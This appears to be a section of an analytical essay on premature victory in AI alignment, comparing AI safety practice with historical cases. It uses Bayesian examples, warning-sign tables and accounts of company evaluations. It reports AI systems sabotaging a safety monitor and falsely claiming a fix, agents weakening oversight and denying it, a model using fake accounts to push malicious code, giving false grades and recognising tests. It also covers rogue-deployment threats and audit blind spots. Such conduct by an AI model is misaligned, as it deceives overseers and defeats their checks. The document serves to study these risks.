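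Success may also be making the monitoring harder to sustain. The 2025 ozone hole was among the smallest in decades, but Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports that the network of ground stations tracking the recovery is shrinking. The problems include ageing instruments and the closure of a calibration centre in Japan, but they don't prove that anyone became complacent. The weather caused a greater loss of ozone in 2026, so one good year is not much reassurance, although NOAA (2026) says the long-term recovery is still on track.

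AI developers would find this kind of monitoring hard to copy. CFC-11 lasts for decades and spreads around the world, so a few remote stations can detect a secret factory anywhere. An AI agent that misbehaves inside one company's computers may leave no trace anywhere else.

### Which causes are general

Some of the causes in the historical cases are specific to particular hazards. Antibiotic resistance requires something that reproduces, and risk compensation requires people who feel safer. We can't assume that either will occur in AI just because it occurred elsewhere.

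Barkett and colleagues concentrate on organisations instead. They identify four general causes and argue that all of them are present at AI companies:

| Cause | Their evidence from AI |
|---|---|
| Pressure to produce | Companies race one another, and the United States races China |
| False assurance from past success | Companies treat good test scores and trouble-free releases as proof of safety |
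| Information that doesn't reach decision-makers | Safety researchers have resigned, saying that products came first |
| Weak independent oversight | Companies write, run and enforce their own safety policies |

A cited review of 33 studies found such patterns in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. This supports the claim that the causes are general, but the review would be more informative if it showed that safer organisations had fewer of these patterns.

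Barkett and colleagues' evidence from AI is uneven. Competition and self-regulation are easy to observe. The resignations are weaker evidence of blocked information, because someone who resigns after losing an argument may have been heard. They also argue that a company can complete every safety process and still drift towards disaster. That is true, but if both following and breaking the rules can be signs of drift, it is hard to say what would count as evidence against drift.

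The most general cause of declaring victory too early is reading too much into limited evidence. A short record without accidents is weak evidence that an AI agent is safe, just as it was for the Shuttle. Testing a language model against known attacks reveals as little about unknown ones as it does for an antivirus scanner. These points would hold even without the historical cases, and they don't require AI companies to resemble NASA. The history is evidence that capable people overlook them.

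AI researchers have borrowed some of the tools that older industries developed to guard against such mistakes. One is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) argues that safety cases for alignment differ greatly from established practice and rarely consider how to manage hazards throughout a system's life. If so, a company could produce a safety case without getting much of the protection that safety cases offer in older industries.

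### What is different about AI

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Many critics say the two are too different to compare, since AI is software with thousands of uses and private companies develop most of it. Hatz replies that researchers can still use the comparison to find concepts, identify failed policies to avoid, and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. They can also learn from working out why a nuclear policy would not work for AI.

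That is a good defence of history as a source of ideas, but the alignment argument uses history as evidence of how likely something is, which requires the cases to be more similar. Hatz also cites other scholars' warnings that we cannot see what would have happened otherwise, that the historical record may be biased, and that there is only one nuclear age to study.

Writers can also easily draw different lessons from similar events. Barkett and colleagues take from Three Mile Island that warnings failed to reach the right people. *From Model Training to Model Raising* (2025) takes from Chernobyl that engineers cannot make an unsafe design safe by adding devices to it, and concludes that developers should teach models good values from the start of training. Both lessons may be right, but the accidents can't show which matters more for AI. People who doubt that AI is dangerous also appeal to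 history. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) describes their argument that earlier patterns of innovation will repeat and that familiar approaches will work again, and replies that more capable technologies may bring bigger and less predictable problems.

Several differences favour AI developers:

- **They can retrain a model.** Anthropic released a model with better safety training within two months of one with a known weakness. The polio programme could not replace its vaccine stockpile nearly as fast.
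- **They can copy it.** NASA flew the Shuttle 135 times, but a developer can put identical copies of a model through a million tests.
- **They can look inside it.** Researchers can measure a model's internal activity and change it to see what happens, although they understand only part of what they find.
- **They have no outside enemy breeding against them.** Some people do try to trick models into misbehaving, but a model's own bad tendencies don't multiply in the wild as resistant bacteria do.

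Each advantage has limits. A developer that has let the public download a model can't recall every copy. A million tests provide little evidence about situations unlike any of them. Identical copies share the same flaws, which can appear everywhere at once. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) considers whether different training methods would fail together for the same reasons. It suggests adding monitoring and adversarial tests, which operate differently from training and might still work when training fails.

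Another difference makes alignment harder. Natural selection can favour a mutation in bacteria only after it arises by chance, whereas training adjusts a model directly towards whatever scores well, even if that means fooling the grader. Developers can change the score, which doctors could never do with natural selection, but developers first have to notice what they are rewarding.

The hazard also changes faster in AI than it did with smallpox. The smallpox virus changed little between 1967 and 1977, so ten years of experience with it remained useful. AI models gain new abilities every year, so a method that controlled last year's model may not work on the next one.

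Finally, some failures may be impossible to reverse. Many people died when malaria returned, but health workers could spray again. Governments could likewise crack down on illegal CFC-11. If AI systems took control, people might not get a second attempt. History can't show how likely such a failure is, because a civilisation that suffered one might leave nobody to record it.

On balance, the differences weaken the comparison, but they don't settle whether it overstates or understates the risk for AI alignment. AI developers can correct mistakes faster than most earlier fields could, if they notice them in time.

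### How much a good test result should change anyone's mind

Bayes' rule shows when a good result is weak evidence. All the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose there is a 30% chance that an alignment method is sufficient, and that a sufficient method passes a certain test 95% of the time. Let *r* be the share of insufficient methods that also pass. After a pass, the chance that the method is sufficient is:

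(0.30 × 0.95) / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × *r*)

| Insufficient methods that pass (*r*) | Chance of sufficiency after a pass | After a fail |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 31% | 18% |
| 30% | 58% | 3% |
| 5% | 89% | 2% |

A pass barely changes the estimate if insufficient methods pass 90% of the time, but nearly doubles it if they pass 30% of the time. The good results in the argument's conclusion are therefore weak evidence only if *r* is high.

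Repeating an easy test doesn't help much. Ten passes in a row on the 90% test raise the estimate to only 42%, even if the ten results are independent. Two independent passes on the 30% test raise the estimate to 81%. If the second test has exactly the same blind spots as the first, though, the estimate stays at 58%.

We can't estimate *r* well from famous failures. The history of premature victory includes only countermeasures that first reduced the measured harm, so all of them passed some early test. It leaves out both insufficient countermeasures that failed at once and lasting successes. The cases do prove that *r* is above zero, and they suggest what raises it. One cause is training on the test, as with the Claude models that stopped blackmailing in tests but still behaved badly elsewhere.

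AI developers can estimate *r* better than doctors or rocket engineers could, because they can deliberately train models with hidden faults, run the usual tests and count how many of the faulty models pass. The estimate's accuracy depends on how closely the planted faults resemble natural ones, which may be harder to find, but it comes from tests on AI models rather than from an analogy with malaria.

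A good result also becomes weaker evidence as models change. Suppose that each new generation has a one-in-five chance of breaking a method that worked on the previous one. Unless developers test again, a 58% estimate falls to 46% for the next generation and 29% after three, slightly below the starting point.

The result also depends on the starting estimate. Someone who starts at 80% would reach 93% after a pass on the 30% test, while someone who starts at 30% would reach 58%. Optimists and sceptics can therefore agree about a test and still disagree about alignment. A collection of famous failures is a bad reason to choose the lower starting estimate, because nobody knows how many successes it leaves out.

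### The cost of doubting something that works

People can also make the opposite mistake and keep doubting a countermeasure that is good enough. Seat-belt sceptics gave too much weight to a small and uncertain harm. If officials had refused to believe that smallpox was gone, doctors would have gone on giving people a vaccine that occasionally killed them.

Suppose that *p* is the chance that a countermeasure is sufficient, *H* is the harm if it isn't and nobody does anything more, and *e* is the share of that harm that further work would prevent. The work is worth its cost, *C*, if:

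(1 − *p*) × *e* × *H* > *C*

If *p* is 58%, *H* is 100 and *e* is one half, the expected benefit is 21. The work is therefore worth doing if it costs 5 but not if it costs 30, even though the countermeasure has a 42% chance of being insufficient.

Money and researchers are limited, so work on one danger takes them away from others. This is true even for an AI catastrophe, where *H* could be so large that the formula seems to justify almost any expense at almost any *p*. If Garriga-Alonso is right that today's alignment methods will probably be enough, some alignment researchers could do more good by working on the misuse of AI or on something else. Delaying a safe model also does harm if the model would have helped doctors treat patients. And a developer that distrusts a good training method may replace it with a worse one.

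Continuing to doubt that a problem is solved doesn't always require expensive precautions, though. Health officials stopped vaccinating against smallpox but went on investigating rumours of cases, and governments could keep measuring CFC-11 without closing more factories. An AI developer can likewise release a model that has done well in tests and still pay people to look for faults in it.

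## Signs that an alignment method is being treated as a solution too early

Low-effort checks are only useful if people know what to look for. The historical cases suggest eight signs that a developer is treating an alignment method as a solution too early. Each sign can also appear when the method is good enough, so it helps to know what evidence would show that the sign is a false alarm.

| Sign | What to measure | Worrying reading | What would count against it |
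|---|---|---|---|
| Own test | Misbehaviour on the training test and on new cases | It falls only on the training test | It falls as much on cases that outsiders wrote |
| No failure rule | Whether a written rule defines failure | No rule, or a rule without consequences | A full rule, published before testing |
| Unproven test | The share of deliberately faulty models that the test catches | A low share, or nobody has tried | A high share, even when the faults are hidden |
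| Loosened criteria | Old and new versions of each threshold | Thresholds loosen as models get close to them | New evidence justifies the change |
| Less effort | Safety staff and spending, alongside measured misbehaviour | Both fall together | Staff move to harder problems and monitoring continues |
| More autonomy | What agents may do, and why | Good scores on old tasks justify new permissions | Permissions follow tests of the new task |
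| Dependent judges | Who pays, selects and can censor the evaluators | The developer can block bad findings | Evaluators choose what to examine and publish freely |
| Other explanation | How often the model could have done serious harm | It rarely had a chance | It behaved well when it had a real chance |

### Scores and failure rules

To see how well training carries over, a developer can divide the improvement on new cases by the improvement on the training test. If misbehaviour falls by 90% on the test and by 45% on new cases, half of the improvement has carried over. A result near zero would be worrying if the new cases are about as hard as the old ones. Anthropic had this problem with the blackmail test and then changed its training. By December 2026 the problem had partly gone away, but Greenblatt still found that released models behaved worse on hard tasks than the company's assessments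 suggested.

The polio programme showed why people should define failure before they start. A failure rule for an alignment method needs a number, a date and a consequence. For example, a developer might write that if outsiders find serious deception in more than three of 300 new tests by June, it will stop running the model unsupervised. The developer could still break the rule, but everyone would see that it had.

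OpenAI has partly done this. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes four claims that OpenAI has listed for Apollo Research to check. One is that models have not tried to subvert their developers' controls during internal use, which a single confirmed attempt would disprove. The consequences of disproving a claim are less clear. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is starting a similar project at OpenAI. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms, which cover who will receive the findings but not what OpenAI has to do about them.

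### Can an audit catch a planted saboteur?

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tested its own pre-release audit by training models to sabotage the company. The researchers started with a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that knew Anthropic's internal code and told it to sabotage the company's work. They then deleted those instructions from the transcripts and trained three new models on what remained. Two models without sabotage training served as a comparison. When someone asked one of the saboteurs to repair a crashing safety monitor, it stopped the monitor from detecting anything and reported that the problem was fixed.

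An automated auditor produced about 2,100 test conversations. A human auditor, who did not know which models were the saboteurs, had two hours to study the results and classified all five models correctly. Coin tosses would get all five right once in 32 attempts. But by the 95% rule used for the Shuttle's flights, catching all three saboteurs rules out only a miss rate above 63%.

On its own, the automated auditor flagged only one of the three saboteurs. It almost always mentioned the sabotage in its notes on individual conversations, but this evidence didn't stand out in the averages or the overall summary because many other conversations contained milder misbehaviour. The human auditor found the other two saboteurs by reading the conversations with the worst scores. All three saboteurs and the two harmless models scored worse than the released Sonnet 4.5, so a developer that rejected every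 model with a worse score than the released one would have caught all the saboteurs but also rejected both harmless models.

This was an easy version of the check. Treutlein and colleagues had not trained the saboteurs to hide their aims, to limit themselves to flaws that look like honest mistakes, or to behave well when they recognise a test. They say their automated auditors have not been effective at finding sabotage that looks like honest mistakes, which may show up only in a model's average performance. METR had similar doubts when it reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. It thought the model might have weakened the alignment assessment by recognising tests, and it knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed.

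Anthropic's search for security incidents provided another check, partly by accident. Its first scan, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four known incidents. In a later and much larger scan, the first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed them. Anthropic reports that this scan found all four incidents again, so they served the same purpose as planted faults. But all four came from tests that one outside company had built, so finding them again is weak evidence that the scan would catch other kinds of incidents.

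Filters are not alignment methods, but they need this kind of check too. Anthropic disclosed in its August risk report that a filter against chemical and biological weapons had a gap it did not notice for eleven months, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). A planted request for forbidden information could have exposed the gap within a day.

By December 2026, Anthropic had shown that its audit could catch a model that sabotages openly, as long as a person reads the transcripts. It had much less evidence about models that hide what they are doing.

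### Changes to safety frameworks

The Responsible Scaling Policy is Anthropic's voluntary framework for limiting catastrophic risks. Earlier versions committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not implement the required safeguards before its models reached the next level of capability. In February 2026, version 3.0 dropped that commitment and turned some safeguards, including a high standard of protection against theft, into recommendations for the whole industry. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the company did not lower any safeguard already in place. Version 3.0 also added the risk reports that METR has since reviewed.

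Anthropic cited competition as its reason. An executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor. OpenAI had made a related change in April 2025, allowing itself to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

The new criteria are looser, and they came as models were approaching the old ones. But neither company argued that alignment methods had made the old rules unnecessary, so the changes don't fit the definition of premature victory well. Anthropic also changed its written policy in public, whereas polio officials dropped requirements without changing their plan. Still, the changes removed one consequence of failure.

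Anthropic issued four more versions between April and July, ending with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Its August risk report lists updated thresholds for AI that automates AI research and for AI that helps to develop new biological or chemical weapons. A new threshold may be clearer or stricter than the old one, so frequent changes don't prove that the policy has loosened. The company's policy page includes marked-up comparisons for several versions, so outsiders can more easily check whether it has.

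A company can also leave a threshold alone and describe its position generously. In the public version of the August report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version was less definite, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that figure was more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". That seems right, because nobody can measure research speed precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

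### Safety staff and budgets

The best-known closure of a safety team came before the good test scores. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. It dissolved the team in May 2024, after both leaders had left. One of them, Leike, complained that safety had come second to products. His complaint was about priorities, and nobody at the time was claiming that alignment had become easy.

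Outsiders have no comparable figures for safety staff and budgets at the main developers in 2025 and 2026, so they can't tell whether safety effort has fallen along with measured misbehaviour. Individual departures don't show this either, because Garriga-Alonso and Benton left their jobs for nearly opposite reasons.

Even accurate headcounts would be hard to interpret. Suppose a company's safety team grows from 50 people to 75 while its total staff grows from 500 to 1,500. The team is 50% bigger, but its share of the staff has halved. Neither figure shows whether the team can keep up with its work. If the number of agent runs that need checking also rises tenfold, each team member has nearly seven times as many to check. The number of runs per team member would be the most useful ratio for companies to publish, along with how much of the checking they have handed to AI. A fall in safety staff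 might also be reasonable if the remaining staff have moved to harder problems, much as Stewart's health service moved money to chronic disease while still watching for infections.

Outside effort to evaluate AI companies has grown. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces a team of six at OpenAI for four months. These teams are small compared with the companies, but the growth in outside evaluation is a move away from declaring victory too early.

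### More autonomy for agents

AI agents now do much of the work of building the next models. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Those figures depend on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

METR's figures are more independent but no more precise. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny reports that METR would not have been surprised by a multiple near 1.3 or 3, and that METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old rate.

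Companies give agents more work mostly because the agents are useful, but they justify it partly with good test results. Treutlein and colleagues explain that Claude writes research code, generates training data, monitors other agents and helps assess new models. Anthropic's first sabotage risk report cited its pre-release audits as evidence that Claude was unlikely to undermine this work. The planted saboteurs show that those audits are evidence only against fairly open sabotage. A model that quietly does poor safety research would be much harder to catch, and its work might affect the next model.

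METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whether agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a rogue deployment, meaning a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. METR concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have made it withstand serious efforts to stop it. It expected that to change substantially within months.

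By Fortune's count, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by mid-October, most from May or June. A few days later it described two more recent cases, according to ABC News. In both, agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one agent then falsely denied doing so. An earlier incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, led to a Senate hearing in September. In written testimony for the hearing, METR's president, Chris Painter, said policymakers needed reliable information about what AI systems had actually done (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026).

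Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Any system that checks models just before release has this serious weakness, since agents may already have been working inside the company for months.

A count of published incidents is hard to interpret because it rises when agents misbehave more, but also when companies run more agents, search harder or disclose more. Malaria programmes have the same problem, since a country that stops testing reports fewer cases. Publishing the incidents therefore counts somewhat in OpenAI's favour, even though the incidents are bad news.

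People have also taken autonomy away from agents in some cases. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer into approving malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The Institute no longer enables internet access as standard in its cyber tests, according to Anthropic. Overall, though, agents had far more freedom in December 2026 than in January, and the tests of their behaviour had not improved nearly as fast.

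### Who judges the developers

Until recently, developers had a great deal of control over outside evaluations. For its report on the four companies, METR let any participant withdraw before approving the release of its information, so a company with bad results could have dropped out without readers knowing. METR also admits that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and it said that it depended on good working relationships with the companies. However, the companies could not veto the final report, which was an improvement on earlier agreements.

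Access has since grown. In October 2026 Anthropic gave a METR team employee-like access, as Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced. The company says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced projects with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside models. The terms of three of these arrangements differ considerably:

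| Arrangement | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Employee-like, for six staff | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but has no veto |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, within agreed limits | OpenAI can request redactions, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models, with OpenAI deciding on requests for more | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |

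OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access in September. Transluce says its access is not comparable, and many safety researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short of the promise. Mowshowitz agrees, but thinks the evaluators are credible and that people should still be glad the work is happening. He also thinks Goodfire's part looks more like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

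Several of the terms do protect the evaluators. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs and equipment, will report which requests for access OpenAI refused, and will send its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can tell readers when OpenAI refuses. Disclosing refusals matters because readers who know that something is missing can trust the conclusion less.

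But they don't replace the missing evidence. According to METR, much of what Anthropic removed from the assessment of its research speed had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have read it differently if they had seen it.

Anthropic also asked Claude Mythos 5 to review the August risk report, and gave it access to internal messages, documents and code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. With that much access, the model might spot errors that people miss, so its review is useful as a list of points for people to check. It is not useful as a second opinion, because the report assessed the risk from Mythos 5 itself, and Claude models have knowingly given false grades in experiments when they disliked the consequences of a true one.

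### Other explanations for a good record

METR attributes the low current risk mainly to limited capabilities. Another possible explanation is that models recognise tests. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested after the incident, but XenoSpectrum reports that they disagree about why newer models did better, which might be because of improved training or because the models noticed they were being tested.

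Counting real opportunities helps check the first explanation. Anthropic's first scan found three incidents in about 141,000 transcripts, or one in 47,000. In the Institute's test, Mythos 5's rate was about one run in five, nearly 10,000 times as high. But the models and tasks were different, and in many of the 141,000 transcripts Claude probably had no reason to try to access the internet, so much of the gap may have nothing to do with alignment.

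Ordinary use also provides some evidence, but less than it seems to. In its review of the Opus 4.6 report, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but said its confidence rested partly on the public having already used the model for weeks without a major incident. Like the Shuttle's warm-weather flights, those weeks tested the model only under the conditions that happened to occur.

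Anthropic did not treat its own record as proof of safety. It raised its misalignment rating after the security incidents, although it thought its arguments probably still supported the lower rating. The Next Web reports that the change reflected uncertainty rather than new evidence of danger. A company declaring victory would be unlikely to raise its rating for that reason.

### Would the signs have raised false alarms?

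A list of warning signs is only useful if few of its signs appear when nothing is wrong. The table applies the list to the historical cases, replacing "more autonomy" with "more exposure", which means that people take larger risks because results look good. The scores are rough judgements, and another person might score several of them differently.

| Case | Signs present | Premature victory? |
|---|---|---|
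| Smallpox eradication | Less effort | No |
| Seat belts | Other explanation, in the early studies | No |
| Ozone treaty | Less effort, dependent judges | No |
| Image-classifier defences | Own test, unproven test, dependent judges | No, but most defences failed |
| Antivirus signatures | Own test, dependent judges, other explanation | Partly |
| Antibiotics | No failure rule, less effort, more exposure, other explanation | Partly |
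| Malaria eradication programme | Unproven test, less effort, other explanation | Yes, in cutting research |
| Polio vaccine switch | No failure rule, unproven test, loosened criteria, less effort, dependent judges, other explanation | Mostly |
| Space Shuttle | Loosened criteria, more exposure, dependent judges, other explanation | Partly, since work on the seals continued |
| Nuclear power before Fukushima | Other explanation | Partly |

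Every case shows at least one sign, so a single sign is weak evidence that a field has declared victory too early. Smallpox officials ended vaccination when cases reached zero, which fits the sign "less effort", but they were right to do so. Unlike those who declared victory too early, they had tested their searches for remaining cases and kept their criteria. For the ozone treaty, the sign "dependent judges" was a false alarm about the treaty as a whole but a correct warning about the official production figures.

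Requiring three signs works better. That rule flags five of the six cases that were at least partly premature victories, missing only Fukushima. Among the other four, it raises one false alarm, for the image-classifier defences, which would still have been useful because the defences did not work. The list may be better at finding countermeasures with weak evidence than at finding people who have stopped trying.

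Those results are too good to believe, because the signs came from these same cases and whoever scores them already knows how each case ended. Suppose someone considers 40 possible signs, each no better than a coin toss. Any one sign has about a 5% chance of matching the outcome in at least eight of ten cases, so there is about a 90% chance that at least one of the 40 will do so, even though it predicts nothing. A list built from these cases will fit them too well, just as a model trained on a blackmail test does well on that test.

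Under the three-sign rule, Anthropic would get a warning in December 2026 for looser criteria, more autonomy and a good record with another explanation. If the table's rates are accurate, such a warning is about 3.3 times as likely in a case of premature victory as in other cases (5/6 divided by 1/4). That would raise a 30% probability of premature victory to 59%. The true ratio is probably much closer to 1, and Anthropic's published corrections and higher risk rating are evidence against premature victory. OpenAI would be harder to score because it has published less about how it tests its alignment methods.

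A fair test of the list would need cases that weren't used to make it. Researchers could draw safety measures at random from old government or industry records, including unremarkable ones that worked, and have other people score each measure using only documents from before its outcome was known. If the signs still separated the failures from the successes, developers and regulators would have a much better reason to act on them.
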